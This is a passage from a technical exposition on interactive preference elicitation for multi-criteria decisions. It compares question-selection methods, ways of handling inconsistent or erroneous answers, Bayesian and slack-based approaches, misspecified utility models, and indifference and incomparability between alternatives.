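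2. It creates new weights by mixing pairs of weight vectors from the pool, and changes some of them at random. It then adds the best alternative for each of the new weights.
3. It asks the person to compare the incumbent in the pool with its challenger until the minimax regret within the pool falls to a threshold.
4. It keeps the alternatives whose scores are closest to the winner's and goes back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

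Step 2 diversifies and step 3 intensifies. The mixing never leaves the polyhedron, because a mixture of two allowed weight vectors is also allowed.

Breeding weights works much better than breeding solutions. In one test, the program had to choose 50 of 100 items by five criteria. When it bred weights, the value of its final choice was on average 0.09% worse than the best possible. When it bred selections of items, the loss was 5.4%, although it asked fewer questions (33 instead of 43). Combining two good selections may produce a poor one, whereas each new weight vector leads to an alternative that is best, or nearly best, for somebody.

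The table compares RIGA with other methods for choosing routes through 50 cities, where routes are judged on six criteria and utility is a weighted sum. RIGA used a fast approximate method to find the routes.

| Method | Questions | Seconds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGA | 24 | 12 | 0.3% |
| Corner method | 23 | 173 | 0.2% |
| Local search around the incumbent | 34 | 29 | 1.7% |
| Generating good routes first, then asking | 31 | 485 | 2.4% |
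| NEMO, a genetic algorithm that breeds routes | 20 | 149 | 9.5% |

The local search shows what can go wrong with too little diversification. It uses many weights to choose its starting route, but then considers only routes that differ slightly from the current one. When criteria could reinforce or offset each other in the simulated people's preferences, it needed 153 questions and had a loss of 4.8%, compared with 32 questions and 1.1% for RIGA. But for choosing items with a weighted sum and six criteria, the local search had a smaller loss than RIGA, 0.1% compared with 0.7%, although it took ten minutes and 53 questions, while RIGA took less than a second and 14 questions.

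The number of questions in RIGA can't exceed a known limit, because the size of the pool and the number of rounds are fixed and the person compares only members of the pool. The computing time is limited too, at least for the simpler forms of utility, if the program can solve the problem quickly for known weights. But a better alternative may never enter the pool. The corner method does guarantee the quality of its recommendation, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. With the more complicated preferences and only four criteria, there were about 4,500 corners after 25 questions, and the method exceeded its limit of 30 minutes.

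More recent work has made choosing questions faster. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) generate 10,000 random alternatives before the interview and choose questions from this pool. They solve the full problem only once, after the last answer. For routes among 20 cities, an older method took 52 seconds to choose a question, while the new one took 0.004 seconds. With 100 cities, the older method exceeded its five-minute limit, while the new one took 0.05 seconds, after up to 20 minutes building the pool.

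To choose a question, the program keeps 25 estimates of the person's weights. It gives each alternative the score

(1 − γ) × average utility + γ × standard deviation,

where both figures are taken over the 25 estimates. The average favours alternatives that are probably good, and the standard deviation favours those about which the estimates disagree. The program also sorts the pool into five clusters with similar scores on the criteria. It picks two clusters at random, and the question compares the highest-scoring alternative in one with the highest-scoring alternative in the other.

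A program that always compares its two highest-scoring alternatives will often show the person two nearly identical routes. Without the clusters, 98% of the pairs would have come from the same cluster. The simulated people were also indifferent more often (8% of answers instead of 0.7%), and the average loss rose from 0.5% to 13.5%.

### When to change from one kind of question to the other

An analyst who wants to ask both kinds of question needs a rule for switching between them. One option is to diversify once no alternative near the incumbent could beat it by much. RIGA does this when the minimax regret within its pool falls to a threshold. Benabbou and colleagues tested several thresholds, which appear to be shares of the initial regret, on the problem of choosing 50 of 100 items by five criteria.

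| Threshold | Questions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.3 | 13.9 | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 0.44% |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 0.57% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 cut the number of questions by two thirds and increased the loss by about a tenth of a percentage point. Finding the exact winner in each pool makes little sense when the next round may bring in something better. Raising the threshold above 0.3 saved hardly any more questions. For a weighted sum, 0.3 looks like a better compromise than the 0.5 that Benabbou and colleagues recommend.

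A program can also shift gradually from favouring uncertainty to favouring average utility. Defresne and colleagues set γ to 1/t for question t, so uncertainty accounts for the whole score at the first question, half at the second and a tenth at the tenth. When the program had to configure a computer, the average loss was 2.2% with this schedule, 2.7% when only average utility counted throughout and 8% when only uncertainty did. The schedule was only slightly better than ignoring uncertainty, perhaps because it gives uncertainty little weight after the first few questions. Defresne and colleagues did not compare it with slower schedules.

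A slow fall in regret is another possible signal to change how the program picks pairs. Benabbou and Lust's results suggest this rule, since regret fell more slowly after about 30 questions when the program kept asking about the incumbent. But they used each way of picking pairs for a whole interview and did not test switching between them, so the rule is only a proposal. It could also give false alarms. With the eight flats that each excel on a different attribute, for example, no choice of pairs would reduce regret before the last comparison.

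The analyst could also switch when a large part of U remains untested, though this too is only a proposal. The remaining volume alone is a poor measure, because it doesn't matter if the incumbent is necessarily optimal. A better measure is the share of the remaining weights under which some alternative beats the incumbent by more than a tolerated amount. Suppose B is the incumbent and the person has said only that she prefers it to C, so w is between 3/8 and 1. A then beats B by more than one point whenever w is above 3/4, which is 40% of the remaining range. The analyst can estimate this share by drawing weights at random. Unlike maximum regret, the share is smaller when a large loss occurs in a tiny corner of U than when the same loss occurs in half of it, but it depends on treating all weights as equally likely.

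If the alternatives may change later, the analyst should reduce the whole of U, including the parts that don't affect the present choice. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) takes this approach and cuts the polyhedron through its analytic centre at every question, without an incumbent. Zilberstein and colleagues show that minimax regret can serve the same purpose if the program computes it over imaginary alternatives like those in their sieving method, here all arrows of length 1 with no negative components. If the true weights are u, the loss from choosing an arrow û is

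1 − u · û = ½ × (distance between u and û)².

A maximum regret of ε²/2 therefore means that the estimated weights are within ε of the true ones. With these alternatives, a program can't make its regret small while leaving a large part of U untested, because a different alternative is optimal for each direction of the weights. So how much of U an incumbent-based method leaves untested depends on the alternatives as well as on the rule for choosing questions.

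If the program computes the maximum regret over all of U and all the alternatives before it stops, a poor switching rule may lead to extra questions but not to a poor recommendation. RIGA doesn't make this final check, since it computes regret only within its pool. Benabbou and colleagues suggest combining RIGA with the corner method to obtain a guarantee. The program could, for example, let RIGA choose most of the questions and then find the best alternative at each remaining corner. If one of these beat the recommendation by too much, the interview would continue.

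## Wrong answers, wrong models and comparisons that people cannot make

A program that searches all of U can still recommend the wrong alternative if the person has given a wrong answer. Suppose her true w in the five-alternative example is 0.6, so B is worth 7 points to her and A is worth 6.8. The two are hard to tell apart, and she says she prefers A. The analyst concludes that w is at least 5/8, where A is always best, so he recommends A as necessarily optimal. Asking "A or B?" again could reveal the mistake, but questions about other pairs won't. If she answers those correctly, she will prefer A to C, B to C and E to D, just as someone with a w of 0.7 would.

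This mistake leaves her only 0.2 points worse off, but others do more harm. If w is 0.3 and she misreads the question, she also ends up with A, which is 3.2 points worse for her than C. Asking "A or C?" would expose the contradiction, but the analyst doesn't ask because he thinks he already knows the answer. Questions whose answers he can predict don't shrink U, but one or two of them at the end of an interview are a quick check for mistakes. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance of getting through ten questions without a mistake is only 35%.

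### Finding the answers that conflict

If the person says she prefers A to B and C to A, w must be at least 5/8 and at most 1/2. The polyhedron is empty, so the linear programs have no solution. With many answers and attributes, it may not be obvious which answers cause the conflict.

A simple method goes through the answers one at a time. The program removes an answer and checks whether the remaining ones still conflict. If they do, it leaves that answer out; otherwise, it puts it back. After one pass, the remaining answers still conflict, but removing any one of them would end the conflict.

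The result depends on the order, so there may be a smaller conflicting set. To find the smallest, the program can check single answers first, then pairs, then triples. A theorem by Eduard Helly limits the search because, with n attributes, inconsistent answers always include a set of at most n that can't all be true. For three attributes and 20 answers, the program has to check at most 1,350 sets.

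Finding the fewest answers to withdraw is a different problem. The program gives each answer a switch yₖ, which is 0 if the answer counts and 1 if it doesn't, and solves

minimise y₁ + y₂ + … + y_K

subject to u(aₖ) − u(bₖ) ≥ −M yₖ for every answer "aₖ over bₖ", with u in U.

Here U is the utility set before any answers, and M is a number so large that the inequality has no effect when the switch is 1. Suppose the person has given four answers: A over B, C over A, D over E, and B over C. Withdrawing "A over B" resolves every conflict and leaves w between 3/8 and 1/2, where B is necessarily optimal. To keep "A over B", she would have to withdraw two others.

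In *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model*, Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues studied how to resolve such conflicts in multi-criteria decision aiding (MCDA). Mousseau, Dias and Figueira (2006), in *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models*, added the option of relaxing a judgement instead of deleting it. Their algorithms use people's confidence in each judgement to propose repairs that those people are likely to accept.

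The person should make the final decision about how to repair the model, because the smallest repair isn't always the right one. Cailloux and Destercke give the example of a recruiter who discovers that his past choices were biased against a social group. He may want a model that contradicts those choices, even if they are consistent.

### Slack in the inequalities

The analyst can also allow for errors before any conflict appears. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, assume that small random shocks affect how much a person likes each alternative when she compares it with another. The answer "a over b" then gives the weaker constraint

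u(a) − u(b) ≥ −εₖ,

where the slack εₖ is zero or positive and all the slacks together can't exceed a budget Γ. The constraints are still linear. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, their formula for 95% confidence gives a budget of about 0.74 for ten questions. It grows with the square root of the number of questions.

With a budget of 0.4, the mistaken answer "A over B" implies only that w is at least 0.575, so the true value of 0.6 remains in U. But A is no longer necessarily optimal, because B could be better by up to 0.4 points. Other questions about the five alternatives can't rule this out. If the person repeats the answer and the budget stays the same, the possible loss falls to 0.2, because the budget now has to cover the error in both answers. An analyst needs to tolerate a small loss, since one who insists on zero regret might never finish, even if the person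 answers every question correctly.

Slack allows for small errors but not large ones. When w is 0.3, the answer "A over B" is wrong by 2.6 points, which is more than a budget of 0.4 can cover. Wei and colleagues describe an older method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that handles large errors by letting the program reverse a limited number of answers. Vayanos and colleagues consider this too cautious, because it treats an absurd mistake as no less plausible than a slight one. The method does use up questions quickly, because if one answer may be wrong, the first answer rules out nothing.

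Vayanos and colleagues also choose questions with errors in mind. Their program looks for the question whose least helpful answer would leave the highest guaranteed utility. This is the utility that the recommendation is sure to have under every remaining utility function. They tested the program on 50 simulated people for each data set, with and without inconsistent answers. On a scale where 0 is the guarantee with no questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge, it reached 0.91 on average after ten questions. Random questions reached 0.54, and the four rival methods reached between 0.25 and 0.50.

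This comparison favours a program designed to maximise the guarantee. The simulated people would care more about how good the recommended alternative really was. By that measure, the new program did slightly worse on average, with a mean rank of 4.3 after ten questions against 4.0 for the best rival. It did better in the worst cases, where its recommendation ranked about 14th and the best rival's about 19th. It therefore seems most useful when a very bad recommendation would do serious harm, as in the case Vayanos and colleagues had in mind, where an agency chooses a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people.

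### Counting mistakes

Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, don't exclude any weights outright. Before the interview, their program draws several thousand random weight vectors. For each vector, it counts how many of the person's answers would be mistakes if those were her true weights. The counts for the four conflicting answers above are as follows.

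| Range of w | Answers that would be mistakes | Number | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3/8 | A over B, B over C | 2 | C |
| 3/8 to 1/2 | A over B | 1 | B |
| 1/2 to 5/8 | A over B, C over A, D over E | 3 | B |
| 5/8 to 1 | C over A, D over E | 2 | A |

The program keeps the vectors whose count is within a margin κ of the lowest, and stops when the same alternative is best under all of them. With a margin of 0, it would stop here and recommend B. Escamocher and colleagues use a margin of 2, so it would continue, because A and C are each best under a vector with only one more mistake.

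They compared this method with minimax regret and with a Bayesian method, which uses probabilities over U. The comparison used 1,000 alternatives, all potentially optimal at the start, and 10% of the answers were wrong. For 100 simulated people, the table shows the average number of questions and how often each method found the best alternative.

| Attributes | Counting mistakes | Minimax regret | Bayesian |
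|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 questions, 100% | 4.6 questions, 60% | 12.1 questions, 97% |
| 4 | 22.2 questions, 100% | 7.8 questions, 34% | 17.9 questions, 99% |
| 5 | 30.4 questions, 97% | 11.9 questions, 34% | 26.5 questions, 97% |
| 6 | 35.9 questions, 100% | 16.7 questions, 28% | 35.9 questions, 100% |

The regret method was right about as often as one would expect if a single wrong answer usually led to a wrong recommendation. The chance of making no mistake is about 62% over 4.6 questions and 17% over 16.7. The method that counts mistakes avoided most of these failures but took two to three times as many questions. It was about as accurate as the Bayesian method and much faster, taking 0.04 seconds per question instead of 2.6 to 5.5. In a separate test with four attributes, it found the best alternative 94% of the time when a fifth of the answers were wrong.

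Escamocher and colleagues also proved that the chance of a wrong recommendation approaches zero as the margin grows. They assumed that the person's mistakes are independent, that each answer has a probability below one half of being wrong, and that one of the sampled vectors ranks every pair of alternatives as she does.

The doubtful assumption is independence, because people's errors can be systematic. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which two groups chose between the same programmes against an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read how many people would be saved and the other how many would die, and their preferences differed in a predictable way. If an analyst words every question in the same way, the answers may be consistent but all biased. The analyst then sees few apparent mistakes, and asking more questions doesn't help.

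### Probabilities instead of proofs

After each answer, a Bayesian program multiplies the probability of each function in U by the chance that someone with that function would give this answer, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose all values of w are equally likely at first and one answer in ten is wrong. After the answer "A over B", the probability that A is best rises from 37.5% to 84%. If the person then says she prefers A to C, it rises to 95%. It never reaches 100%, because the program never rules out a function completely.

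"Necessarily" therefore no longer has its strict meaning. With slack, a necessarily optimal alternative is best under every function that fits the answers to within an allowed amount of error. When the program counts mistakes, a necessarily optimal alternative is best under every sampled function that fits the answers about as well as any other. With probabilities, the analyst can say only how likely an alternative is to be best.

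Calvo Pascual and Mazurek give a simple upper limit on the chance that the leading alternative isn't the best. They add up each rival's probability of being better than the leader. If there are two rivals, with 3% and 2% chances of being better, the leader has at most a 5% chance of not being the best. The limit tends to overestimate this chance when several rivals are close to the leader. If the assumptions about the person's preferences and errors are realistic, the limit still holds when the program bases its questions on earlier answers, because its choices depend on her true preferences only through those answers.

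### When no function in the family fits

*Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) notes that inconsistencies can arise from violations of the model's axioms as well as from faulty information. A person may answer every question correctly and still have preferences that no weighted sum can represent.

This happens when attributes complement each other. Suppose A to E are crates of bicycle parts, where the first score is the number of frames and the second is the number of wheels. A mechanic wants to build as many bicycles as possible. She can build one from A (10 frames, 2 wheels), three from B (7, 7), two from C (2, 10), four from D (4, 8) and three from E (6, 6).

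An analyst who assumes a weighted sum asks "A or C?", and she says C. He asks "B or C?", and she says B. Under this model, her answers put w between 3/8 and 1/2, so he tells her that B is necessarily optimal. Her answers are correct and consistent with each other, but she gets three bicycles instead of four. The analyst had ruled out D before the interview because it is never best under a weighted sum. If he had asked her to compare B and D, she would have chosen D, which under the model implies a w of at most 1/4 and contradicts her other answers. A good way to check the model is therefore to ask about an alternative that it has ruled out.

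When the answers don't fit, the analyst has to find out whether the person made a slip or the model is wrong. The analyst can repeat the questions whose answers conflict. People often correct a slip, but the mechanic would give the same answers every time.

Branke, Corrente and colleagues (2015), in *Using Indifference Information in Robust Ordinal Regression*, say that if no additive function fits, the analyst can look for the cause or accept the misfit and continue. In an early method for fitting sums of curves, the suggested remedies were to divide the curves into more pieces or choose the function with the smallest errors. More pieces can reproduce the mechanic's ranking of these five crates, but in any sum of curves, going from two frames to four still adds the same amount however many wheels she has. In practice, the extra frames give her two more bicycles if she has eight wheels and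 none if she has four.

The concave functions that Argyris and colleagues use do fit her preferences, provided that half a bicycle counts as half. With that larger family, D would remain a candidate. But a larger family also makes necessary optimality harder to establish, because an alternative must be best under every function in the family that fits the answers. An alternative that meets this condition for the larger family also meets it for the smaller one, but the reverse need not hold. Whether B is necessarily optimal therefore depends on the family, and the analyst should name it when he gives the result.

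### Close enough to be equal

In the first example, the person had to choose between two alternatives she could hardly tell apart. The analyst could have let her say "about equally good" and required only that the two utilities differ by no more than a threshold.

If the threshold is half a point and w is 0.6, the person says that A and B are about equally good, and the analyst concludes that w is between 0.5625 and 0.6875. The true value stays in U. Neither alternative is necessarily optimal, but each is at most half a point worse than the other, and C, D and E are worse than both. The analyst can stop and let her take either one. If she says instead that she prefers A, he can conclude that A is better by at least half a point, so w is at least 0.6875. This rules out more values of w than the usual cut, so it does more harm if the person is less discerning than the analyst believes.

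With a threshold, "about equally good" isn't transitive. If three flats have utilities of 7, 6.6 and 6.2, the person can't tell the first from the second or the second from the third, but she prefers the first to the third. An analyst who treated the first two answers as equations would find that the third contradicts them.

*Efficient pairwise preference elicitation allowing for indifference*, by Branke, Corrente, Greco and Gutjahr, compared several rules for choosing which pair to ask about next when people may answer that they are indifferent. The aim was to find the person's favourite in as few questions as possible.

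In their 2015 paper, the same researchers also proposed a different kind of question. If someone prefers a to b, they ask her to improve b until it is just as good as a. This should narrow down U much faster than an ordinary comparison, but their only test was one worked example with eight alternatives and four attributes. Six ordinary comparisons settled eight pairs. Three comparisons and three matching answers settled about the same number. (The paper lists nine, but one of them conflicts with the person's own answers.)

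They expect a mixture of the two kinds of question to represent preferences more faithfully, because choosing and matching involve different ways of thinking. But choosing and matching gave conflicting results in the beach study, so one person's answers to both kinds of question may be impossible to reconcile.

### When the person can't compare

Some people have no preference between two alternatives but don't find them equally good. Suppose a person's considered view is only that w lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and nothing more precise is true of her. A is better than B for some of these values and worse for others, so she tells the analyst that she can't compare A and B.

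If he records this as "equally good", he gets w = 5/8, where A and B tie for best. He then tells her that both are necessarily optimal, so she can choose either. But at w = 0.3, which her view includes, A is 3.2 points worse than C. The false equation rules out C, although she said nothing against it. A tolerance of half a point would still exclude C.

To tell whether someone finds two options equally good or can't compare them, an analyst can offer to postpone the choice for a small price. According to Cailloux and Destercke, Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed to infer that she can't compare the options if she is willing to pay, since she would have no reason to pay if she found them equally good.

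When a person cannot compare some alternatives, there may be no necessarily optimal one. Let V be the set of functions that represents her preferences, so that she prefers one alternative to another only if every function in V agrees. Her correct answers never remove a function in V from U, so an alternative that is best under every function in U is also best under every function in V. If no alternative is best under every function in V, no number of correct answers will make one necessarily optimal.

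In the example, she can compare only two of the ten pairs: she prefers B to D and B to E. After asking about all ten, the analyst knows only that w is at least 1/4.

He can still learn from the replies "can't compare". Since she can't compare A and B, V contains a function with w above 5/8, where A is best. Since she can't compare B and C, V also contains a function with w below 3/8, where C is best. No alternative is best under both, so after these two replies he can stop looking for one that is best under every function in V.

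He can then tell her that A, B and C are each best for some values of w that fit her view, and that the choice depends on how much the first attribute matters to her. He can also work out that, with w at least 1/4, B is at most 3 points worse than the best alternative. Questions about hypothetical trade-offs can reduce this figure. If she would give up three points on the first attribute to gain seven on the second, w is at most 0.7. If she would also give up three points on the second to gain seven on the first, w is at least 0.3. B is then at most 0.6 points worse than the best alternative, compared with 3.2 for A and for C. This is a good reason to suggest B, though it doesn't prove that she ought to prefer it.

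Some methods allow options to be incomparable. Cailloux and Destercke describe a simplified, three-attribute version of one such method, ELECTRE III. One option counts as at least as good as another if it scores at least as well on two attributes and isn't two or more points worse on any. By this rule, (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0) are incomparable. The first scores at least as well on only one attribute, while the second is better on two but is vetoed because it is two points worse on the third. Because this incomparability is part of the model, asking more questions wouldn't remove it.

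### Making up one's mind

The opposing view is that people who say "I can't compare them" often haven't thought about it yet, and that questions help them think. Cailloux and Destercke cite studies in which people changed their preferences after further thought or after seeing the same problem in another form. Leonard Savage reported that this had happened to him. Cailloux and Destercke also describe a model by Dubra and Ok in which a person knows some comparisons intuitively and works out others by reasoning from them. On this view, an analyst who accepts "can't compare" too readily denies the person a chance to form a preference.

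This is a good reason to let people reconsider, but not to force an answer, since Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects were less consistent when they had to choose. If people construct their preferences during the interview, the order of the questions may also affect the result. Someone who first compares flats by rent may come to care more about rent than she would have if the interview had begun with location. A flat can then be necessarily optimal given her answers, even though different questions would have led to another flat.

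The analyst can test for this by repeating an early comparison at the end, with different wording and the two alternatives in reverse order. If the person now answers clearly and gives the same answer a few days later, she has probably formed a preference. If her answer changes with the wording, it is safer to withdraw the inequality and tell her which alternatives are still potentially optimal.
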